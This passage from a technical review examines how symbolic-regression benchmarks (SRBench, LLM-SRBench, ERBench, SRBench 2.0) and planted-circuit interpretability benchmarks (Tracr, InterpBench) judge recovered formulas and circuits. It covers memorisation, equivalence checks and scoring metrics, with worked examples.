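| Hard | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| All | 26.7% | 44.7% |

The list is stricter than SRBench's check in one way, since 2f no longer passes when the true formula is f. This makes the rise more striking, but Martinek changed much more than the check.

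The most important other change is probably the limit on complexity. Martinek limited each search to formulas at most 50% more complex than the reference. This excludes many overlong formulas that fit well. It also gives the program information about the length of the answer that a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have. Martinek acknowledges that the limit introduces some bias. The searches also excluded certain combinations of functions, such as a sine inside another sine.

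The two studies also differed in which formulas they scored. For each problem, Matsubara and colleagues scored only the formula with the smallest relative error on validation data. FastSRB gives credit if any of the best formulas at any inspection is on the list, so a correct formula can count even if the program would have ended up recommending a different one. Martinek argues that this is harmless without noise, because only another acceptable formula should displace a correct one if the program ranks formulas by what makes them useful.

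The computing budgets also differed. Matsubara and colleagues allowed up to 100 training sessions with different settings within 24 hours, whereas Martinek ran five searches of at most 30 minutes each, on 200 training points. Martinek also left out three hard problems that repeatedly caused trouble in SymPy, but this hardly matters, because excluding them would raise the earlier result to 27.4% at most.

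We can't tell how many of the 18 percentage points came from the list recognising correct answers that SymPy had missed, because Martinek did not score the same returned formulas with both checks. The pairs in the table show that such answers exist, but not how often PySR returned them.

Some developers adapt their programs to SRBench's check. Zheng and colleagues left extra scale factors and offsets out of their program's pre-training formulas. They say these additions can improve the fit but may introduce terms that prevent an exact match.

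### Checking at random points

The alternatives to algebra differ in the errors they tend to make and in what they cost.

| Check | Rejects correct answers when | Accepts wrong answers when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | its rules do not lead to a constant | the code drops a small coefficient that matters | about 2.55 seconds per check |
| Curated list | nobody has added the form yet | a person adds a wrong form | human inspection of new forms |
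| Random points | rounding errors exceed the tolerance | the formulas are too close at those points | about 0.03 seconds per check |
| Language model | the model misses an identity | the model sees an identity that does not hold, or only the constants are wrong | at least one model call per pair |
| R² threshold | the constants are too inaccurate | a wrong formula fits well enough | almost nothing |

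The times come from Kahlmeyer and colleagues, who compared SymPy with a numerical check for ERBench. The numerical check evaluates the answer and the true formula at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100. The answer passes if their difference or ratio is the same at every point, within a small tolerance.

They tested both checks on the Feynman problems. For each formula, they made an equivalent version with SymPy commands such as expand and factor, and a different version by replacing the first variable x₀ with x₀ + 1. Both checks classified every pair correctly, but the test was easy because SymPy can usually reverse its own rewrites, and adding 1 to a variable generally changes a formula a great deal. No pair differed only by rounded constants or a small missing term.

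Kahlmeyer and colleagues also compared the recovery rates under the two checks and found no difference, so they now use only the numerical one. This comparison is better evidence than the one on constructed pairs because it uses the rates they wanted to measure. But most of the programs they evaluated recovered few or no formulas, so there were few correct answers on which the two checks could differ.

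A fixed range works poorly for formulas with real physical constants. An object with rest mass m moving at speed v has the relativistic mass m/√(1 − v²/c²). Suppose a program returns just m. At 100 metres per second, the fastest speed in the test, the ratio of the two formulas differs from 1 by less than 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio of the two rounded Doppler formulas differs from 1 by about 7 × 10⁻¹², over a hundred times more. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the equivalent Doppler formulas on these points would also accept m as the formula for relativistic mass.

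Better test points solve this particular problem. At 10⁸ metres per second, about a third of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 6% greater than m, while the two Doppler formulas differ by only 0.001%. The tester therefore has to know where the formulas give clearly different values, just as someone comparing two circuits has to choose prompts on which they could behave differently.

### A language model as the judge

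Some newer programs return formulas as Python code, which algebra programs may not be able to read. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether formulas were equivalent. Before each comparison, they removed comments from the code and replaced the constants with placeholders. GPT-4o then wrote out its reasoning and gave a yes-or-no verdict.

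Because the check replaces the constants, a program that finds the right form from noisy data no longer fails for giving 3.002 instead of 3. But the check also misses wrong constants, which may include a wrong sign if the sign is part of the constant. Shojaee and colleagues measure numerical accuracy separately, so a reader can see when a formula with the right form makes poor predictions.

To validate the judge, two of the researchers assessed 130 randomly chosen problems themselves. GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs on 123 (94.6%). This rate is hard to interpret on its own because correct answers were rare in the benchmark. If 10% of the sampled answers were correct, a judge that always answered "no" would match the researchers 90% of the time.

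The direction of the seven disagreements also matters. If GPT-4o had wrongly accepted all seven answers, it would have raised the recovery rate in the sample by 5.4 percentage points. That distortion would be small for a program that recovers 60% of the formulas but very large for one that recovers 5%. Shojaee and colleagues report only the overall agreement, not how many errors went each way.

Across methods and language models, higher recovery rates, as judged by GPT-4o, were associated with smaller errors on data outside the training range. This gives some further support for the judge. Its verdicts are unlikely to be mostly noise, though the association is little evidence that any single verdict is right.

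### Using R² in place of a check

In *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*, Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026) first tried SymPy but dropped it because it rejected too many equivalent formulas. They instead count a formula as recovered if its R² is above 0.99 on noise-free test data. This threshold also allows for the inexact constants that noise produces.

A threshold of 0.99 allows a typical error of 10% of the target's standard deviation. One of their five test functions shows how much this can hide:

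f = 2.5x₁⁴ − 1.3x₁³ + 0.5x₂² − 1.7x₂,

with both variables spread evenly between −3 and 3. The two terms in x₁ have variances of about 2,916 and 176, and the two terms in x₂ have variances of about 1.8 and 8.7. The second variable therefore accounts for only 0.34% of the total variance. A program could return 2.5x₁⁴ − 1.3x₁³ + 1.5, which leaves out x₂ entirely, and reach an R² of about 0.997. It would count as having recovered the function.

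This function is also one of the two on which Billa and colleagues' method improved most over its competitors. The same threshold applied to every method, so the improvement is a real gain in accuracy, but the method may or may not have found the right form more often.

A tester can tolerate inexact constants while still requiring the correct form. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets almost every constant vary but treats whole-number exponents as part of the structure, so x³ does not match x. An answer may contain extra terms if removing each one changes the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation, but such answers are counted separately from exact ones. A missing term counts as a failure, however small it is.

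The answer must also match the target to within a thousandth of the target's standard deviation at every training point, both with and without any extra terms. This limit is at least a hundred times stricter than the typical error that an R² of 0.99 allows, but without the rule about structure, some wrong formulas would still pass. Between x = 50 and x = 100, for example, x² + 4.3 differs from x² + log x by at most 0.4, well within the limit of about 2.2, so it fails only because the logarithm is missing.

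## LLM-SRBench and ERBench, built after the old equations became known

An equation benchmark can stop being useful because every good program solves its problems, or because its answers are so well known that a program can return them without working them out from the data. Since 2025, researchers have responded by testing programs on disguised equations, secret equations and real measurements.

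### Easy problems and known answers

The Nguyen formulas, from 2011, show how a benchmark becomes too easy. One of them is x³ + x² + x, which a program can build as x + x × (x + x × x), using four operations and five copies of x. Four operations can form 14 differently shaped trees, and each operation can be +, −, × or ÷, so there are only 14 × 4⁴ = 3,584 formulas of this size. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. With 13 operations, there are about 50 trillion.

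Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested equation-recovery programs on 40 of the Feynman equations. With five data points per variable, UDFS, which systematically tries short formulas, recovered all 40, while PySR recovered 96.5%. With 80 points per variable, both recovered every equation, so the test was saturated and could no longer be used to distinguish them.

A benchmark can be saturated on one score but not on another. When Zheng and colleagues ran PySR on the Nguyen formulas, it fitted nearly all of them almost perfectly but recovered few. The set was therefore little use for ranking programs by fit, though it could still help rank them by recovery.

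A different problem with the Feynman equations is that they appear in textbooks and all over the web. A language model given columns called "mass", "speed" and "kinetic energy" can write ½mv² without using the data. Shojaee and colleagues say that language models often succeed on the older benchmarks in this way. In tests that ask an AI agent to name a function planted in a network, the agent might likewise guess the function without examining the network.

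In *LLM-ACES* (2026), the language model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of the 63 problems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations. In each of 100 rounds, the model received its best equation so far and that equation's error. *LLM-ACES* takes the exact matches as a sign that the model recalled the equations, though the model could have found some of the shorter ones by trial and error.

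### Rearranged and invented equations

Shojaee and colleagues released LLM-SRBench in April 2025 to make recitation harder. Its first part, LSR-Transform, contains 111 rearranged Feynman equations. One original equation gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x².

Solving it for the frequency ω gives

ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²).

In the rearranged problem, E becomes an input column and ω becomes the target. The physics stays the same, but few textbooks print the resulting formula.

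Shojaee and colleagues made 471 rearrangements of 100 equations. They discarded 53 that SymPy could not solve and another 307 that were too long compared with the original equations, which left 111. The length limit was meant to ensure that the new problems were hard because they were unfamiliar rather than long. Each problem comes with a description and the meaning of every variable, since the benchmark is for methods that use scientific knowledge.

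The second part, LSR-Synth, has 128 equations that mix familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemical reaction, for example, the concentration A of a substance often falls at a rate of kA or kA². GPT-4o supplied such standard terms and invented others, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Shojaee and colleagues combined the two kinds, checked that each resulting equation could be solved numerically, and had GPT-4o judge whether it was new. Two subject experts then checked whether the equations were plausible.

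The invented equations cover chemistry (36), biology (24), physics (43) and materials science (25). These total 128, but later papers report 129, with 44 in physics. Each equation has 5,000 data points, and the last 500, ordered by time or temperature, are used to test extrapolation.

### Error curves as signs of memorisation

To show that the old equations were a poor test, Shojaee and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeatedly propose formulas for the Feynman problems and for their own new problems. The error dropped sharply within the first few iterations on the Feynman problems but fell more gradually on the new ones. The model's formulas for the Feynman problems were also much closer in form to the true ones.

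A search guided by data usually improves in steps. It might find the largest term first, then a correction, then a better constant. A model that has memorized the equation can skip these steps.

An easy problem can also produce the same curve. For example, anyone who starts by multiplying the two inputs will find F = qE, the force on a charge, on the first guess. Shojaee and colleagues partly address this by comparing Feynman equations with rearranged equations of the same length. Averaged over their methods and language models, performance was considerably worse on the rearranged equations, even among the shortest ones, so length alone does not explain the difference.

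LLM-SRBench's selection of problems may have exaggerated the contrast. The paper describes removing rearranged equations that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without any data, and the curves come from the same model. Removing a model's easiest problems makes its error fall more slowly on the rest. The paper's step-by-step count of removed equations omits this filter, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

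A more direct test keeps the data and hides the variable names. *LLM-ACES* does this with ODEBench and concludes that the anonymised version is a fairer test of discovery. If a model does worse once "mass" becomes x₁, the names were helping it. But that does not mean the model was reciting a known equation, because knowing that a column contains angles is also a good reason to try a sine.

Rearranging the equations did not fully solve the problem. Given the descriptions but no data, GPT-4o-mini produced the right form for eight of the 111 equations (7.2%). In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) found that nearly half of the rearranged problems reached a sufficiently small error after their program's first iteration. They suspected memorisation, so they tested only on the invented equations.

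Rearranged equations can also keep recognisable parts of the originals. In the oscillator example, solving for m instead of ω leaves the factor ω² + ω₀² intact. A model that has memorised the original equation then needs only school algebra to derive the new one.

### Scores since the launch

LLM-SR had the best score on the rearranged equations at launch, solving 35 of 111 (31.5%). In this program, a language model writes formulas as Python functions and an optimiser fits their constants. For the invented equations, Shojaee and colleagues report a best score of 28.1%, but that covers only the 25 materials problems. Weighting their results by the number of problems in each field gives a best score of about 14% across all the invented equations.

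Later results on the invented equations are much better for fit than for recovery. In the table, a formula counts as accurate if its predictions are within 1% of the true values on all but the worst 5% of test points.

| Method | Accurate to 1% | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PySR, as tested by Xia and colleagues | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| SR-Scientist (2025), best results | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms (July 2026) | 77.7% | 19.8% |

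SR-Scientist is a language-model agent that writes code to analyse the data and test equations. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HarnessSR, which searches for good prompts and good ways to divide the work among several such agents. On average across three language models, 61.3% of HarnessSR's formulas were accurate to 1%.

The benchmark still distinguishes between methods, since accuracy varies widely and even the best recovery rate in the table is below 20%. With Llama-3.1-8B, *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the average accuracy across the four fields from the previous best of 25.8% to 48.3%. Two months later, *L2G-SR* (2026) reported the best accuracy yet with the same model and with another small one, Qwen3-4B, in all four fields and on the rearranged equations.

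On the rearranged equations, these two papers report accuracy rather than recovery, so their scores are not comparable with the original 31.5%. The best earlier program they cite, using Qwen3-4B, was accurate to within 1% on 50.5% of these equations. *AutoSR* (2026) does check the form of its answers. It recovered all six of the rearranged equations it selected, each in under 17 minutes, but that is little evidence of how it would do on the other 105.

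Accuracy and recovery can also rank methods differently. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested two versions of a program on the invented physics equations. One had 66% accuracy at a 10% tolerance and recovered 2.7% of the equations, while the other had 41% accuracy and recovered 5.0%. With 44 problems, however, the difference in recovery is about one equation.

### A list of terms that beat the language models

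The highest scores in the table come from a method that uses no language model. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed list of terms for each number of variables, with 10 terms for problems with one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three. The lists contain the first three powers of each variable, functions such as sin, exp and log, and some products of variables.

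Their program starts with a weighted sum of the variables. It tries adding each term on the list, refits all the constants, and keeps the term that reduces the error most. It repeats this up to five times. The program is not given the variables' names or the scientific context.

Yao and colleagues then expanded the list with terms suggested by a language model. These terms rarely let the program solve problems it could not already solve. They helped substantially only when the researchers had cut the fixed list down to polynomials.

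Yao and colleagues conclude that an equation can be new as a whole but consist entirely of familiar parts. LSR-Synth prevents a model from reciting the complete answer, but a high score is not evidence that a language model contributed scientific knowledge, because a search through ordinary terms can score higher.

The 19.8% recovery rate should be interpreted with care because the language model that judged the answers could ignore superfluous terms by setting their coefficients to zero, which favors a program that starts with every variable and keeps adding terms. But the model judged each answer ten times, and a single "no" was enough to reject it. The 77.7% accuracy figure does not depend on the judge, and the gap between it and the recovery rate suggests that many of the accurate formulas are good approximations with the wrong form.

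Developers also now know how LSR-Synth's invented equations were made, so they can tune their programs to equations of that kind without seeing the test answers. To train one of their language models, Xia and colleagues generated 1,024 new problems for the same scientific settings as LSR-Synth and checked that none duplicated a test equation. Li and colleagues used parts of this collection to choose HarnessSR's prompts.

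### ERBench and its secret formulas

Disguised equations eventually become public too. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that publishing SRBench's data made it impossible to compare new programs fairly. Competitions in 2022 and 2023 added unknown formulas, but each ran only once. ERBench runs continuously and keeps its test formulas secret. Its leaderboard opened in May 2025, according to the competition's website, *Equation Recovery Benchmark* (2025). A paper describing the design and first results followed in June 2026.

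Developers can practise on 10,000 public formulas. These are less varied than their number suggests, since 5,303 are random combinations of operations and 3,757 come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The other 940 include the Feynman, Strogatz and Nguyen problems and entries from Wikipedia's list of equations named after people.

The test uses 1,000 other formulas. A user requests the data, runs a program on their own computer and submits the resulting formulas. For each request, the website shuffles the problems, the rows within each problem and the columns of input variables. If a secret formula is x₂ − x₁ and the website swaps the two columns, the correct answer for that request becomes x₁ − x₂. The website stores a request number and uses it to recreate the shuffling when it grades the answers.

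The user receives only total scores, and each request number works once. Otherwise, someone could submit many guesses for the same problem and learn which one was right. Totals alone do not completely prevent this, because a user could submit nonsense for 999 problems and a serious guess for one, then tell from the total whether that guess was correct. Shuffling makes it harder to find the same problem again in the next request. But if each problem's numbers stay the same, as they do in the paper's small example, a user could recognise a problem by sorting its target values.

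Secrecy has other drawbacks. The organisers do not run the programs, so they cannot compare computing times reliably or check that a submission came from the program alone. They also keep the method for generating the formulas secret, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the formulas resemble scientific laws.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five programs with their default settings, plus ordinary linear regression for comparison.

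| Method | Recovered | Jaccard index (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

ERBench is therefore far from saturated, but its recovery rates distinguish these programs poorly, since three of the five score zero. Default settings may partly explain this. Operon, for example, recovered 23% of SRBench formulas in the tests by Voigt and colleagues.

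Longer equations are much harder to recover. On the public Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Its recovery rate was also up to about ten percentage points higher with evenly distributed data points than with the irregular mixtures that ERBench uses. Kahlmeyer and colleagues chose these mixtures because some pre-trained programs reliably recover even x² only when the data resemble their training data.

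### Partial credit for wrong formulas

The last two columns of the table give credit for formulas that are partly right. The Jaccard index is the number of parts two formulas share, divided by the number of distinct parts across both, so identical formulas score 1. Suppose the true formula is (x + y) × z and a program returns (x + y) + z.

| Formula | Parts |
|---|---|
| (x + y) × z | x, y, z, x + y, (x + y) × z |
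| (x + y) + z | x, y, z, x + y, (x + y) + z |

The formulas have six distinct parts between them and share four, which gives a Jaccard index of 4/6, or about 0.67. Their edit distance is 1, because changing × to + turns one tree into the other. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also define a scaled version, which divides the edit distance by the total number of nodes in both trees. Here that is 1/(5 + 5), or 0.1. The results table shows the unscaled number of edits.

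This answer is a near miss on both scores, although the two formulas can give very different values. For x = y = 1 and z = 10, the true formula gives 20 and the answer gives 12. The scores also depend on how the software stores a formula. SymPy normally stores x + y + z as one sum of three terms, without a separate part x + y, which lowers the Jaccard index to 3/6.

Linear regression scored 0.25 on this index, almost as much as DSR's 0.28, even though it can only find weighted sums. For the same example, (x + y) × z, linear regression returns something like 0.8x + 1.1y + 2.3z + 0.4. This has 11 parts: three variables, four constants, three products and the whole sum. It shares only x, y and z with the true formula, and the two formulas have 13 distinct parts between them, so the index is 3/13, or 0.23.

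A specialised program can find more of the structure and still score about the same. Suppose its answer contains x, y, z and x + y, but also 12 wrong parts. It then shares four of the 17 distinct parts across its answer and the true formula, which gives a score of 0.24. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute the result to specialised programs often producing long formulas with many wrong parts, while linear regression adds few. They see the result as evidence that programs guided by fit become good at fitting curves but poor at finding formulas.

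Using the right variables is enough to earn about a quarter of the maximum score on the index, so a score of 0.25 is closer to a baseline than to partial success. Linear regression does even better on edit distance, where only PySR beats it.

PySR's lead in the Jaccard index comes largely from the formulas it recovered completely. Its average of 0.49 includes the 29% of answers that were correct, so it doesn't show that the incorrect answers share about half of their parts with the truth, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues interpret it. If the correct answers scored 1, the remaining 71% averaged (0.49 − 0.29)/0.71, or about 0.28. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because correct answers that differ by a constant factor score less than 1. Still, PySR's wrong answers were probably not much closer to the truth than DSR's.

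### SRBench 2.0 and measured data

The developers of SRBench chose a different remedy. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) presented SRBench 2.0 in May 2025, with 25 methods but only 24 datasets, 12 of which have no known formula. To choose these 12, they first dropped every old dataset on which all the earlier methods, or plain linear regression, had an R² above 0.99. They then grouped the remaining datasets by size and by the methods' earlier results, and took one from each group.

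In *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) gives further reasons for the redesign. Of the 122 old datasets without a known formula, 62 were variations on one family of artificial problems, which gave an advantage to methods that suited that family. The new selection includes at most three datasets from it. Averaging scores over so many datasets also hid which methods worked on which kinds of problem.

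Aldeia and colleagues also propose a rule for retiring methods. They would remove a method if nobody maintains its code and it is not among the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity on any of the 12 datasets. They removed solved datasets once, but gave no rule for when to do so again.

The other 12 datasets replace the Feynman and Strogatz equations. Seven contain real measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's 1929 data on the distances and speeds of galaxies. The researchers generated the other five from known laws and added noise. Matsubara and colleagues had criticised the unrealistic values in the old Feynman data, and Aldeia and colleagues wanted problems closer to scientific practice. Some of the new datasets are tiny, such as Kepler's data on the planets, which have six rows.

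Only one method recovered one of the laws. ITEA, a program that builds formulas by repeated mutation, found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to the logarithm of the time they take to pulsate. For Kepler's data, the answer closest to the known law in accuracy and length was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is a planet's distance from the Sun and the formula gives its orbital period, both in standardised units. Its R² rounds to 1.00, but Kepler's third law says that the period is proportional to a^(3/2). The function tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted period levels off. Converted back with the averages of Kepler's six planets, the limit is below 40 years. Uranus, which Kepler did not know, takes 84.

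Aldeia and colleagues standardised every dataset, which probably made some laws harder to recover. Standardising normally means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Leavitt's law is a straight line once the logarithm is an input, and it remains one after this change. But Kepler's law becomes a longer formula with extra constants, so a program can no longer find it as a simple power of *a*.

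Kahlmeyer and colleagues object that SRBench 2.0 ranks methods by predictive accuracy, as in ordinary regression, rather than by whether they recover the correct equation. This matters because a test based on R² would give the planetary formula a perfect score. The criticism is less fair to the datasets with known laws, where Aldeia and colleagues plot each answer's accuracy and length beside those of the accepted law and warn that a formula more accurate than the law may have fitted the noise. But they report no recovery rate, and their main accuracy chart uses each method's best test result from 30 runs, which a scientist with one new dataset couldn't count on getting.

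Recovery is harder to define with real measurements, because the accepted law does not fit them perfectly. Aldeia and colleagues say that no true equation is known for two of the datasets. Using real measurements also does not prevent a language model from reciting a law it has memorised. If it recognises Kepler's data, it can write down the third law without fitting anything.

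## Tracr and InterpBench, transformers with a planted circuit

Planting a circuit is harder than planting an equation, because the tester must make a network compute its answers in one particular way. Tracr calculates the weights directly from a program. For InterpBench, researchers trained networks to follow such programs. Training makes the weights look more natural, but leaves more doubt about whether the network uses the planted circuit.

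### From a program to attention heads and layers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the programming language RASP so that each operation matches something a transformer can do. A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions as an attention head does, using `select` to mark which positions each position should read and `aggregate` to average the values there.

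Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without training. Their main example calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The table shows this calculation for the input x, a, c, x.

| Line of the program | Result | Component |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | first MLP |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position marks itself and all earlier ones | second attention layer |
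| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | second attention layer |

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and determines which values each one can produce. It then builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation, arranges them in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

The components communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every component can read and add to. In this network, the list has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first MLP reads the number that marks an "x" and writes 1 or 0 into the `is_x` slot.

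The attention head in the next layer scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights proportional to e^score. Tracr makes marked positions score about 100 higher than unmarked ones, so unmarked positions get practically no weight. At the third token, c, the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three tokens. Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` slot.

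Because attention layers and MLPs must alternate, the network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. The ground truth is therefore exact, and a tool should report only the first MLP and the second attention layer.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero. Tracr also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, whereas trained networks often pack many features into fewer dimensions, which is called superposition. A tool could do well on compiled networks just by reading these separate dimensions, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on them as a minimum requirement. They add that a tool could also fail unfairly if it relies on properties that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

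"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes an attempt to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream, with all other weights fixed. The network that computes the fraction of x tokens worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also got nearly every answer right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original recorded each token's target position by setting one of several slots to 1, while the compressed network seems to have used a single number.

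This happened even though the training penalised differences between the layer outputs. A network can therefore still perform the planted task after the planted mechanism has changed, which leaves the tester without a ground truth.

### Interchange intervention training

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to train the mechanism directly. It uses resampling, which they call an interchange intervention. The network runs on a base input, but one of its internal values is replaced with the value from its run on a source input. If the network follows a program, making the same swap in the network and the program should give the same output.

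Their example is a network for logical AND, which should return true only if both inputs are 1. The program stores each input in its own variable. The network has two corresponding hidden numbers,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and returns true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs, since the sum is 1.05 for (1, 1) and at most 0.55 otherwise.

When the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we replace the first variable, the program combines a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base and returns true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and returns false. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to replace, there are 32 such tests, and the network fails six. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25%, even though it gives the right output for every input. After one training step on a failed swap, it passed all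 32 tests.

To write the training objective, let P(b; V ← s) be the program's output on base b when variable V takes its value from source s. Let N(b; C ← s) be the network's output when component C takes its value from s. Interchange intervention training (IIT) minimises

Σ Loss(P(b; V ← s), N(b; C ← s)),

where C is the component assigned to V and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Loss is a measure of error, such as the squared difference.

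### The strict version

IIT never tests components that the experimenter has not assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network for 3x + 2 that has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose the circuit node outputs 3x, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three outputs and a constant 2. The two extra nodes cancel, so the network is correct. For a base of 1 and a source of 5, replacing the circuit node's value gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which is also correct. But replacing the value of the node that outputs x gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 instead of 5, so this node affects the output even though the supposed ground truth leaves it out.

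Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. If U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct answer for the base input, the strictness loss is

Σ Loss(y, N(b; U ← s)).

In the example, the squared error is (5 − 9)² = 16. A third term, the behaviour loss, is the ordinary error without any intervention, Σ Loss(y, N(b)). Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

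InterpBench uses this method for all its networks. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the compiled ones, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. Each head in the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one.

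The original evaluation covered 16 of the networks based on Tracr. For the 69 added later, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss. If two components outside the circuit carry the same information and the output needs only one, swapping either alone changes nothing, so the original loss would miss both. The revised loss swaps a random set of outside components at once, including each with a probability of 50%.

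### Is the planted circuit the one in use?

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 original networks until they passed every swap of components inside and outside the circuit on validation data. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the answer. In 11 of the 16 networks, swapping any circuit component changed the answer almost every time. Swapping components outside the circuit almost never did, and the highest rate was 9%, in the network for the fraction of x tokens. In networks trained without the strictness loss, several outside components had large effects.

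In the network that returns its input unchanged, one component of the planted circuit had an effect of 0.00. A tool that leaves this component out still loses recall.

Other kinds of ablation give less reassuring results. In the network that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens, setting the output of the median component outside the planted circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time. One explanation is that the strictness loss allows outside components to add a constant. If a component outputs 2 on every input, replacing its output with the one from another run changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the 2. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

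They also replaced everything outside the circuit with its average at the same time. On two tasks, the circuit alone still gave every answer correctly. On the task of computing the fraction of x tokens, it almost never came within 0.05 of the right value. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised its accuracy to 84.1%, but that is a very loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. A tool that returned exactly the planted circuit would appear to have failed such a test.

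Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging so many components pushes the activations outside their usual range. The original training also swapped outside components only one at a time, so it did little to prepare the networks for changes to many at once. Geng and colleagues later tested ten planted circuits, all from the newer group trained with the revised loss. With everything else resampled from other prompts, the circuits gave the same answers as the full networks 97.33–100% of the time. This suggests that the revised loss helped, but resampling is also closer to the swaps used in training.

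### Scoring a discovered circuit

Once the tester has a planted circuit, they can score a tool by comparing the edges it returns with the circuit's true edges. Precision is the share of the returned edges that are true, and recall is the share of the true edges that the tool returned.

An example network has an input, two attention heads H1 and H2 in the same layer, an MLP called M after them, and an output. The planted circuit is input → H1 → M → output, so three of the nine possible edges are true and six are false. A tool gives each edge a score, and the tester keeps all edges above some threshold. Each row of the table shows the result of keeping its edge and all those above it.

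| Edge | Score | True? | Precision | Recall | Share of false edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → output | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0/6 |
| input → H1 | 0.80 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0/6 |
| input → M | 0.60 | no | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| H1 → M | 0.50 | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 | 1/6 |
| H2 → M | 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/3 | 2/6 |
| the other four | 0.20 or less | no | 3/9 | 3/3 | 6/6 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the tool returns two true edges and one false one, so its precision and recall are both 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds the last true edge.

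To avoid depending on one threshold, testers plot the ROC curve, which shows recall against the share of false edges kept. Here recall reaches 2/3 before the tool keeps any false edges, stays there until it has kept 1/6 of them, and then jumps to 1. The area under the curve is (1/6 × 2/3) + (5/6 × 1) = 17/18, or about 0.94. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, since 17 of the 18 possible pairs are in the right order. Random scores would give an area of about 0.5.

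The area under the ROC curve can mislead when true edges are rare. Suppose a graph has 262 edges, 15 of them true, and a tool ranks 15 false edges first, then all the true ones. Each true edge still outranks 232 of the 247 false edges, so the area is 0.94, but a tester who keeps the top 15 edges would get only false ones.

### Nodes, heads and edges

The score also depends on whether the tester counts nodes or edges. Some tools return nodes, which Gupta and colleagues convert to edges by including every edge whose two ends are both in the circuit. Suppose a tool finds exactly the right nodes in the small example, leaving out only H2. The conversion gives it six edges, but three of them (input → M, input → output and H1 → output) are not in the true circuit, so its precision is 3/6.

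Attention heads cause a similar problem. A head has query, key and value inputs, which many tools score separately. SIIT controls only the head as a whole, so a trained network may use these inputs differently from the compiled one. Gupta and colleagues therefore count the whole head as part of the circuit if any of its three inputs is. This is fair to the tools, but the benchmark then cannot test whether they found the right input.

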